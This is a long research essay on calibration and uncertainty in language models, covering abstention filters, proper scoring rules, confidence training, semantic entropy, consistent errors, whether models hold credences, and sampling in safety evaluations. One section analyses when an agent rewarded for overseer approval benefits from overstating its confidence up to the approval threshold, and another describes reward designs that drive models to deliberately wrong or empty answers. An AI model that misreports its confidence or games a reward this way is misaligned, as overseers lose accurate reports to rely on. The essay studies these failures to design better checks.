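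In the second approach, the unchanged model gave its greedy answer to each question, and a separate scorer estimated the probability that the answer was right. The system showed the answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. The simplest scorer prompted the original model to judge whether the answer was true and calibrated its response on 500 questions with known answers. The learned selector was a copy of the model with a small add-on, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, then calibrated in the same way. Every step is deterministic, so the system makes the same decision each time it gets the same question.

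The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, the simple filter answered 20.2% on average, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The learned selector answered 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. As a share of all questions, right answers rose from about 16% to 26%, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%. Strict text matching can mark valid answers wrong, but a partial check by human reviewers did not change the result.

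Terven and colleagues found no consistent gains from reinforcement learning in their comparisons, but they don't conclude that it can't work. Each run used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, and they did not match the two kinds of training for compute.

Moon also tried to train a model to decide when to answer, but met a more basic difficulty. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 93%. A version trained at four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but the extra sentence disrupted it just as badly.

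A filter outside the model avoids these problems, because raising the threshold can only remove answers. At a threshold of 0.5, Moon's filter let the twelve models answer 46% of questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models were instead told to answer or say "I abstain", 82% of their answers were right, but they answered only 7% of questions, so the filter scored higher.

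However, the filter needs accurate probabilities, and those calibrated on one set of questions may be inaccurate on another. Moon calibrated a filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered too often and scored worse than always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had the same problem when they moved their selector from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. The selector scored better than the simple filter but worse than replying "I don't know" to every question.

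## Can one answer carry its own uncertainty?

The most serious objection to scoring distributions is that users see only one reply, and a good distribution doesn't help someone whose reply is false. This objection applies especially to the model whose q matches p, which gives the unlikely answer C one time in ten and still gets the best possible Brier score.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed judging AI systems by their individual statements. Its standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Judges would consider what information the system had, but not why it made the statement or whether the statement harmed anyone. Evans and colleagues thought that enforcing only honesty, meaning a match between statements and beliefs, would be insufficient.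 It is unclear what counts as an AI system's belief, and training that rewards a falsehood might produce a system that believes it.

By this standard, a plain "C" is negligent in the running example, because such answers are false nine times in ten. It is negligent even though the model gives C exactly as often as C is right. A plain "A" is harder to judge, because Evans and colleagues say that a statement that is more likely true than false may still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves. "Probably A, but the records are poor" should be acceptable, even on the 400 questions where A is false.

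The standard doesn't depend on q, but it still requires something like p. A judge who learns only that the painter was born in B can't tell whether "A" was a careless answer or a reasonable one. To decide, the judge has to estimate how likely A was given the available evidence, which means asking how often such answers are right on similar questions.

Evans and colleagues would allow almost any claim with suitable caveats. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. They recognise that systems might then add caveats to every statement, which people would ignore as they ignore terms of service, but they expect users to prefer systems that avoid this. Expressing less confidence always makes a violation less likely under their standard, so the standard gives developers no reason to make the expressed confidence accurate, whereas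 a scoring rule can give them one.

### Scoring an answer and its confidence together

Ferro's proof that one reply per question cannot reward q = p applies only to replies that name an answer and nothing else. A reply such as "A, 60%" also contains a probability, which a tester can score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the score

y − (s − y)²,

where s is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the Brier penalty for a single probability.

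Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. Then y averages p, and (s − y)² averages (s − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the formula for success rates earlier. Subtracting the second from the first gives an expected score of

p² − (s − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence to state is therefore p, and an answer with an honest confidence earns p² on average. Since p² increases with p, the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. In the running example:

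| Reply | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| A, 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| B, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| C, 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The best reply gives the always-A model's answer with the matching model's probability for it. A model that sampled its answer from p and labelled each answer with its probability under p would average only 0.244, because it would sometimes give B or C. This score therefore discourages unlikely answers, as a user would want, and lets the user see the uncertainty without asking twice.

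In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same formula, written as a loss, as strictly proper for the most likely answer and its probability together. It is not proper for the whole distribution. If B and C swapped probabilities, "A, 60%" would still be the best reply, so a traveller who had already ruled out A would learn nothing from it about where to go next. A model could instead list a probability for every town and receive an ordinary Brier score, but Damani and colleagues consider this generally impractical when there are very many possible answers.

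We can treat "I don't know" as an answer that is never right, given with zero confidence, which scores 0. Guessing a birthday at random and honestly reporting a confidence of 1 in 365 scores less than a hundred-thousandth of a point higher. Abstaining and guessing therefore score almost the same, provided the guess comes with an honest confidence.

### One number for every threshold

The same score follows from the rules for abstention. Suppose a user with threshold t accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t, and otherwise treats the reply as an abstention. We have already averaged the marks over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The result was half of y − (s − y)². Adding t to every mark gives the reward scale, on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. This raises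 the average by one half, so it equals one half plus half the score that Damani and colleagues use. In the running example, "A, 60%" averages 0.68, compared with 0.60 for giving everyone A and 0.50 for always abstaining.

A model that states its confidence can serve users with different thresholds without knowing them. A quiz player can accept "A, 60%", while a pharmacist can reject an answer about a drug with the same confidence. Open rubrics cannot do this because they rely on a threshold stated in the question, and users rarely give one.

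Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that weighting the thresholds unevenly also produces a strictly proper score, as long as every range of thresholds has some weight. One of their versions gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a capped form of the log score. All scores built this way favour the more probable answer, because a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every threshold.

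Adding the log score to the reward for correctness provides no such guarantee. On average, "A, 60%" would then earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. A model would earn more by giving a deliberately false answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that giving correctness more weight can't remove the problem entirely, because the log penalty has no upper limit.

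The failure also appeared in a small experiment. A model received up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. After training with the log version, it answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was only 0.02. On ordinary questions, the log version did not collapse and performed only slightly worse than the Brier version, so the risk of collapse depends on the task.

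### Training models to state a confidence

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which come mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer.

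They compared this model with one trained only for correctness and then prompted for its confidence. They also trained a second copy of the base model as a classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
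| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty greatly reduced calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the correctness-only model was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to state a confidence. The classifier was a stronger baseline, and its calibration error was only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than that of the model trained with the Brier penalty. In a separate experiment on maths, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10, and the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the classifier requires running a second large model.

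When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, without a reward for correctness, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. They prevented this by applying the penalty only to the analysis and the confidence, so that it could not influence the answer.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also trains only the confidence. After the model answers, the method reads the probability the model gives to each confidence from 0 to 100 and averages the squared errors, weighted by those probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to output "60" or "90", the loss is (0.36 + 0.81)/2 = 0.585. Like single-answer accuracy, this loss is linear in the model's probabilities, so it is lowest when one output has all the probability. That is desirable here because the favoured output is the percentage closest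 to the true chance of being right.

Li and colleagues trained three small instruction-tuned models on HotpotQA and tested them on that and four other question sets. Average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA itself, the Qwen model's error was still 0.42 after training. A proper loss is the right training objective, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will become well calibrated.

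Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method, putting a threshold in the prompt and applying the matching penalty in the reward. This failed because the threshold had little effect on how often the model abstained, and the model abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where it should always have answered. They then used the Brier reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, to state its confidence on competition maths problems.

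They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for a version trained only for correctness, and its calibration error was 0.18 instead of 0.56. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time. GPT-5, which they only prompted for a confidence, did so 71% of the time even though it solved 68% of the problems, so a model can be better at recognising its own errors than a much stronger one.

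Wu and colleagues also tested the maths-trained model on SimpleQA's factual questions without further training. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means that its stated confidence averaged around 50%. A model that gave every answer 6% confidence would have had an error near zero. The stronger evidence of transfer is that the model gave right answers more confidence than wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56%.

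### Several answers, several claims

Confidences that look reasonable one at a time can be inconsistent with each other. Asked where a painter was born, a model might say "A, 70%" in one conversation and "B, 60%" in the next, though the painter can't have been born in both towns. Damani and colleagues checked for this by sampling several replies to each question and adding up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The total should not exceed 100% when only one answer can be right. For the model trained with the Brier penalty, totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar question sets. The model trained only for correctness was worse. Testers still need repeated samples from models that state a confidence, because a single reply can't reveal this inconsistency.

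Some researchers train a model's stated confidence to agree with its sampled answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this agreement faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their models attach a confidence to each sentence, and the main reward depends on how closely that confidence matches the consistency of sampled responses. Other parts of the reward cover accuracy and ordinary calibration.

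The models also predict what share of their confidences will match. Among replies with above-average faithfulness, training gives more weight to those with more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues report that this feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, and that their full method preserved accuracy. In a second stage, another language model turns the numbers into expressions of doubt suited to the reader.

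A faithful confidence matches how often the model would give the same answer if asked again, but it can still mislead users about how likely that answer is to be right. The model that always answers A has a faithful confidence of 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. Whether the frequencies of a model's answers show what it believes is a separate question.

Many replies contain several claims, and readers can't tell from one number for the whole reply which claim to doubt. Wu and colleagues had their model give a confidence for each step of a maths solution. Their training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the steps' confidences into one number before scoring it.

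Multiplying the confidences of a solution's steps can hide errors in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be a suitable confidence for the whole solution even if most of the steps are wrong. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging each step, the calibration error for individual steps was 0.46 before training, 0.31 after training with the product and 0.26 after training with the minimum. The standard of Evans and colleagues calls for a confidence for each statement, but an error of 0.26 is still too large for a reader to take the numbers literally.

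### When the number decides whether the answer is used

Suppose a coding agent states how confident it is in each proposed change, and an overseer approves only changes above some threshold. If the agent's reward includes a bonus for approval, honest confidence may no longer score best. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, calculate when this happens. With a Brier penalty of weight 1, stating exactly the threshold pays better than stating the true probability p whenever

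approval bonus > (threshold − p)².

If p is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.0225, so a bonus of 0.03 is enough to make "75%" the best report, even though the confidence score is strictly proper on its own.

The users in our threshold calculation also accepted only confident answers, but this did not spoil the score because a wrong answer they accepted earned less than an abstention. The approval bonus, however, doesn't depend on whether the change works.

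The overseer can find the exaggeration by comparing stated confidence with results across many similar cases. Detecting a gap of 15 percentage points would take dozens of cases, and detecting one half that size would take about four times as many, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

The overseer could also raise the threshold to compensate. With a bonus of 0.01 and a threshold of 85%, the overseer would approve exactly those changes with at least a 75% chance of working, because the bonus outweighs the penalty for exaggerating by up to 10 points. But the system would falsely report 85% for every change with a true chance between 75% and 85%. If the bonus were above 0.0625, the overseer would approve some changes with less than a 75% chance even at a threshold of 100%.

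The trilemma in the title is that an agent cannot always choose the best action, report its confidence accurately and win approval if some of the best actions have a chance of success below the threshold. This is nearly true by definition, since an honest report on those actions leads to rejection. The formula for when exaggeration benefits the agent is more informative. Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, in which a selection rule picked one of several sampled replies. They confirmed all five of their hypotheses and replicated the results on two further families of open models. This is good evidence that such a rule favours exaggerated confidence, but less direct evidence about what training would do.

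A similar pressure can exist without a formal approval step. If human raters prefer answers that sound confident, adding a Brier penalty when training on their ratings will reduce overconfidence but not eliminate it, according to the same analysis.

Lovén and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to set and enforce advance rules for sending uncertain tasks to a trusted person or a more capable system. The other is to take the confidence from a separate critic whose reward does not depend on approval. This critic must judge the agent's chance of success as well as the agent can, which may be difficult on unfamiliar tasks. Wu and colleagues tested a similar critic, a network trained alongside the model to predict the model's reward. On BeyondAIME, the critic's calibration error was 0.06, lower than that of any model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA, its error was 0.67, compared with 0.46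 for the model trained to state its own confidence.

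## Do answer frequencies show what a model believes?

Training a model to state a confidence that matches how often it gives an answer makes it more honest only if those frequencies show what it believes. Researchers often write as though they do. For example, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no "stable underlying semantic belief". On this reading, a model that answers A 60% of the time is 60% confident that A is correct. Philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence.

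The scores and calibration tests described so far use only answer frequencies, so they work whether or not models have credences. Treating those frequencies as showing what a model believes adds the claim that its answers vary because it is unsure and agree because it is sure.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the best-known method that treats varied answers as uncertainty. An early version appeared in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it into a general detector of what they call confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Confabulations are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

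The method has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw several replies to the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1, with some truncation.
2. **Group.** Put two replies in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital. A second language model makes this judgement.
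3. **Compute the entropy.** Estimate the probability q(c) of each group c, then calculate −Σ q(c) ln q(c).

The standard version estimates q(c) from the token probabilities of the sampled replies. A discrete version counts the replies in each group and works about as well. If ten replies contain A six times, B three times and C once, the discrete version gives 0.90. Ten replies with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30.

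The formula for semantic entropy doesn't include the true answer, so the method needs no labelled data. For the same reason, it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones among questions on which the model has the same answer distribution. In the running example, the model whose q matches p has an entropy of 0.90 on each of the thousand questions, whether or not A is true. Semantic entropy is useful only if a model's answers vary more on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

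Farquhar and colleagues found that answer frequencies often show what a model believes. They tested six models on five sets of questions, using the entropy of the ten samples to predict whether a separate reply, drawn at a temperature of 0.1, was wrong. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. Some failures came from the grouping. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some replies and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method counted the difference as uncertainty.

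Farquhar and colleagues took the results as a sign that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had suggested. The experiments support a weaker claim, that variation among a model's sampled answers predicts error. Farquhar and colleagues also say that the method does not catch errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes it, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes successors that need less computation, including probes that estimate it from a model's internal activity. But its performance varies a lot between tests. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, only a little better than guessing, while a detector that combined it with 30 other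 features reached 0.825. Researchers introducing a new detector may well choose a test that suits it, however.

Asking a model how confident it is does not clearly work better than measuring how often its sampled answers agree. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness. The correlation was 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

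### Questions with many good answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested the hypothesis that a model gives similar answers when it knows and diverse ones when it doesn't. They sampled 200 answers to each question from models with up to 52 billion parameters and measured the entropy over exact strings. On trivia, entropy was lower for the questions the model got right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy became a worse guide as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems and often found several different correct programs for the same one. They concluded that entropy is "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows an answer.

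Grouping by meaning might solve part of this problem, since a judge could group programs that do the same thing, but it does not help when a question has several right answers. One prompt by Kadavath and colleagues asks for a celebrated civil rights leader and lists five suggestions: Martin Luther King three times, and Gandhi and Barack Obama once each. These suggestions have a semantic entropy of 0.95, slightly higher than in the running example. But naming King three times in five does not express 60% confidence that King was a civil rights leader.

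For some requests, the only goal is variety. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, 102 requests for a random city, animal, name or similar item, and drew 100 replies to each. Gemma-3-27B gave only about six different answers per hundred replies, and Qwen3-14B about eleven. Repeatedly naming the same city in reply to such a request doesn't express confidence in any claim about that city, so the repetition is not evidence of a belief.

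The models also sampled poorly when the request specified the distribution exactly, for example by asking for one number from a Poisson distribution with a given mean. Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned them on artificial requests like this. One method trained them on the correct probability of each possible next token, and the other on random draws. On types of distribution not used in training, both methods typically reduced the sampling error by a factor of two to four. Changing the temperature of the original models did not match the fine-tuned models' combination of valid numbers and accurate spread.

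The training carried over to ordinary language in most of the models. With the first method, Gemma-3-27B went from 6 to 40 different answers per hundred, although three of the smallest models gave less varied answers than before. Many models also got worse at school maths. Nothing in the training taught the models about cities or animals, so their answer frequencies changed a great deal without any relevant change in what they knew.

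A developer therefore cannot rely on instructions to produce a chosen q. Telling an untrained model to answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% may give quite different frequencies. If the developer already knows the probabilities, a random number generator takes less computation and samples from them exactly.

### Errors repeated in every sample

A model can also give the same false answer every time. Measures of agreement cannot detect such errors, because the samples agree just as much as they would if the model knew the correct answer.

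How often errors persist across prompts depends heavily on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts and checked which errors remained. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, most errors persisted. On Med-HALT, a medical test, far more of the errors appeared with some prompts but not others, as they would if the models were guessing. The paper also tested four detection scores on TruthfulQA, including entropy and a comparison of samples. All four were significantly related to whether the model's answers were consistent, but none to whether they were right.

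Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy reply is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models. The number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly with size, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

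Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The second result was almost guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for having a single meaning. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so the detector may even rate them as more likely to be wrong than the errors, which can push the AUROC below 0.5.

Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, but some remained useful. A probe trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.75 to 0.86 when tested on the same kind of questions. Adding a probe on a second model, which read the first model's answer, raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.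 Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude on GPQA, but GPQA is multiple-choice, so there are few wrong answers to choose from, and Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports how often three small models gave confident wrong answers on FinQA, a set of financial questions. It counts an answer as confident if eight further samples all agree with it. Confident wrong answers made up 19% of the total for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen was right on 70% of the questions, so nearly two thirds of its errors were unanimous. Llama was right on 60%, and only about one in eight of its errors was unanimous. Errors were therefore harder to detect by asking again for Qwen, the more accurate of the two. On a second financial test, the share of confident errors was 4% to 7% for all three models.

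A model can also keep repeating an error when the prompt is reworded. In Ding's study, students wrote their own prompts, and usually more than one student tested each question. A model was confidently wrong if at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked on 28% of the GPQA questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share was 8% to 15%.

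Such percentages depend on how the tester samples. An answer with a probability of 0.9 will appear in all eight replies 43% of the time, so unanimous replies do not show that a model is certain. Temperature also affects the result. Suppose a model gives two single-token answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. Fifteen draws will all give the first answer 4% of the time at that temperature, but 40% of the time at temperature 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues used.

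*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) avoids a cut-off by dividing a model's total error into bias, the error that repeats across samples, and variance, the error that differs between them. The Brier version of this split is easy to calculate when each reply names one answer. A wrong reply has a squared error of 2 and a right one 0, and the variance is the probability that two replies differ. For the model that matches p, the average error is 2 × 0.54 = 1.08 and the variance is 0.54, so variance accounts for half of the error. It accounts for none of the always-A model's error.

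By the agreement check described earlier, the share is exactly half for any fully calibrated model, and lower for one that agrees with itself more often than it is right. (Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version and asked some models for probabilities instead of single answers, so this benchmark does not apply directly to their figures.)

They found that the effect of model size depends on how difficult the questions are. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent, which fits the pattern Tan and colleagues saw. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Longer reasoning was also associated with more variance, even when they compared replies to the same question. This does not necessarily conflict with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, because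 Althoubi compared models with reasoning switched on and off.

In a long reply, one random draw can make later statements agree with it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on a false claim that directly followed another than on the first in a run. Chakrabarti argues that the model builds on its own earlier text, so its uncertainty falls even though the text is still wrong. For example, a model might pick C as the painter's birthplace one time in ten, then consistently describe a childhood in C. That consistency would come from the earlier draw and would be poor evidence that the model had been confident about C.

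### Do models have credences at all?

The philosophers Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they attribute confidence to a model, and whether those attributions are correct. They argue that researchers usually mean them literally. Many researchers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Such imitation would not be a problem if researchers wanted only well-calibrated numbers.

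Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes of a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This shows that the model contains information about truth, but that information need not be a belief, let alone a degree of belief.

Even if models have credences, sampling may not reveal them. Keeling and Street give the example of a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 replies, from which a researcher might infer a credence of 95%. They accept that frequencies could indicate credences under the right conditions, but they know of no mechanism that guarantees this, and they note that temperature distorts the frequencies. A model's credences, if it has any, are presumably stored in its weights, and a user can change the temperature, and therefore the frequencies,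 without changing the weights. In the running example, the model answers A 78% of the time at temperature 0.5 but 47% at temperature 2, and these cannot both be its credence.

Keeling and Street consider the reply that one particular temperature is correct. Temperature 1 is the natural candidate, since pretraining fits the probabilities at that setting. The choice is harder to defend for instruction-tuned models, whose answer frequencies often match their accuracy better at higher temperatures. Choosing the temperature that gives the best match would not solve the problem either. People can be overconfident, and a method that adjusted their reported beliefs to match the facts would hide their overconfidence.

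Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of semantic calibration supplies part of the missing mechanism, but it only addresses why a base model's answer frequencies would match how often the answers are right. That match could occur whether or not the model has beliefs, so calibration does not settle whether the frequencies show what the model believes.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines credences for models more directly. Its account, the Minimal Assent Connection, assigns strength of belief from a model's next-token probabilities alone, so it does not require repeated sampling. Keeling and Street doubt that next-token probabilities can be read as credences, because these probabilities apply to tokens, whereas beliefs are about propositions.

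Hofweber and colleagues do not think that every language model has beliefs. Carrying information is not enough, since tracks in the snow carry information about passing animals but the snow has no beliefs about them. Beliefs are also held to a standard of truth, so a false belief is defective even if it is useful. The standard for the internal states of a purely pretrained model is how well they help predict text, and a state that helps predict a common falsehood meets it. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the standard, and the states can then become beliefs.

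On this account, instruction-tuned models can have beliefs, but base models may have none. But base models have the answer frequencies that best match their accuracy, while the frequencies of instruction-tuned models are often overconfident. This is compatible with the account, since beliefs can be overconfident, but it makes good calibration seem a poor test of whether frequencies express belief.

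### Checking probabilities against decisions

Beliefs normally guide action, so a model's decisions offer another way to test what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make. The study used four medical diagnosis tasks and four model configurations: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same information and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

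If the probability a model states that a patient is ill is its real belief, it should pass two tests. First, it should reflect everything the model's decision reveals about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability for each of many patients but diagnoses the condition in only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the decisions used information that the stated probability left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Neither test assumes a particular view of how bad each kind of mistake is.

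All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the missing information was often small. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Some of the missing information might be due to rounding, since a model that reports 30% for every patient between 28% and 32% would lose information in the same way. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six gave results compatible with passing, and one failed.

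Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from a nearly rational decision-maker who holds the stated beliefs. They stress that this does not prove the model holds those beliefs, since a sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass. They also checked whether each model's probability for a patient equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact. The two usually differed by a lot, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

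### Which uses need a belief?

We can often tell whether a use of answer frequencies depends on the model having beliefs by imagining that we replace the model with a drum of paper slips. A drum with 60 slips marked A, 30 marked B and 10 marked C has no beliefs, but we can still calculate its accuracy, its Brier score, how often two draws agree and the chance that at least one of four draws is right. These measures therefore don't depend on the model having beliefs. Nor does sending questions with varied answers to a human checker, provided tests have shown that variation predicts error on similar questions. We can also reasonably treat a 60% frequency as a 60% chance of being right if results on labelled questions of the same kind support it.

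A claim that a model lied, or that it sincerely reported its doubts, requires some evidence of what the model believes. A stated confidence trained to match sampled answers is not enough, because it can accurately predict further samples even if the model has no beliefs. Evans and colleagues also propose a ban on negligent falsehoods, which does not depend on what the model believes.

Explanations of a model's decisions also depend on whether its answer frequencies show what it believes. A developer might say that a medical system deferred because it was unsure of the diagnosis, when in fact it treats deferring as the safest reply to any medical question. The two causes would need different fixes. Yamin and colleagues' method works with probabilities from any source, so a tester could ask for a diagnosis many times and use the share of replies that name the condition as the probability. If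 the system's decisions still revealed more about the patients than those frequencies did, the frequencies would not fully capture what the system was acting on.

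## Do single-sample scores mislead safety evaluations?

Developers test models before release partly to learn how often they will do something harmful, such as giving dangerous instructions, revealing private data or deceiving a user. Many of these tests send each prompt once, mark the reply and report a percentage. If the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive, this method gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. A developer who expects a million uses can then multiply that rate by a million to estimate the number of failures.

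One reply per question is also usually the most efficient design, as a variance formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows. Suppose a test has n questions and K replies to each. Let x be the success rate on a question and σ² the variance of the mark from one reply to the next on that question. The variance of the average score is then

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Extra replies reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. A second reply to every question cuts the variance by a third, but doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Even unlimited replies cut it by only two thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of questions.

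How much extra replies help depends on the model. In the running example, all the variance of the always-A model comes from differences between questions, so extra replies do not reduce it. For the model that matches p, sampling accounts for 0.216 of the total variance of 0.248, so a second reply is nearly as useful as a second question.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so related questions can make a test look much more precise than it is. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The same problem could arise in a safety test with a hundred rewordings of one attack.

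Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model answers true/false questions with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding rounds each rate to 0 or 1. This removes the sampling variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one reply per question at temperature 1, so the tester gains no precision and is now measuring a different model.

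### Two models that score 99%

Suppose two models each give a safe reply 99% of the time. Model 1 always fails on 1% of questions and never fails on the rest. Model 2 has a 1% chance of failing on each question. As with pass@k, if a model fails on a question with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

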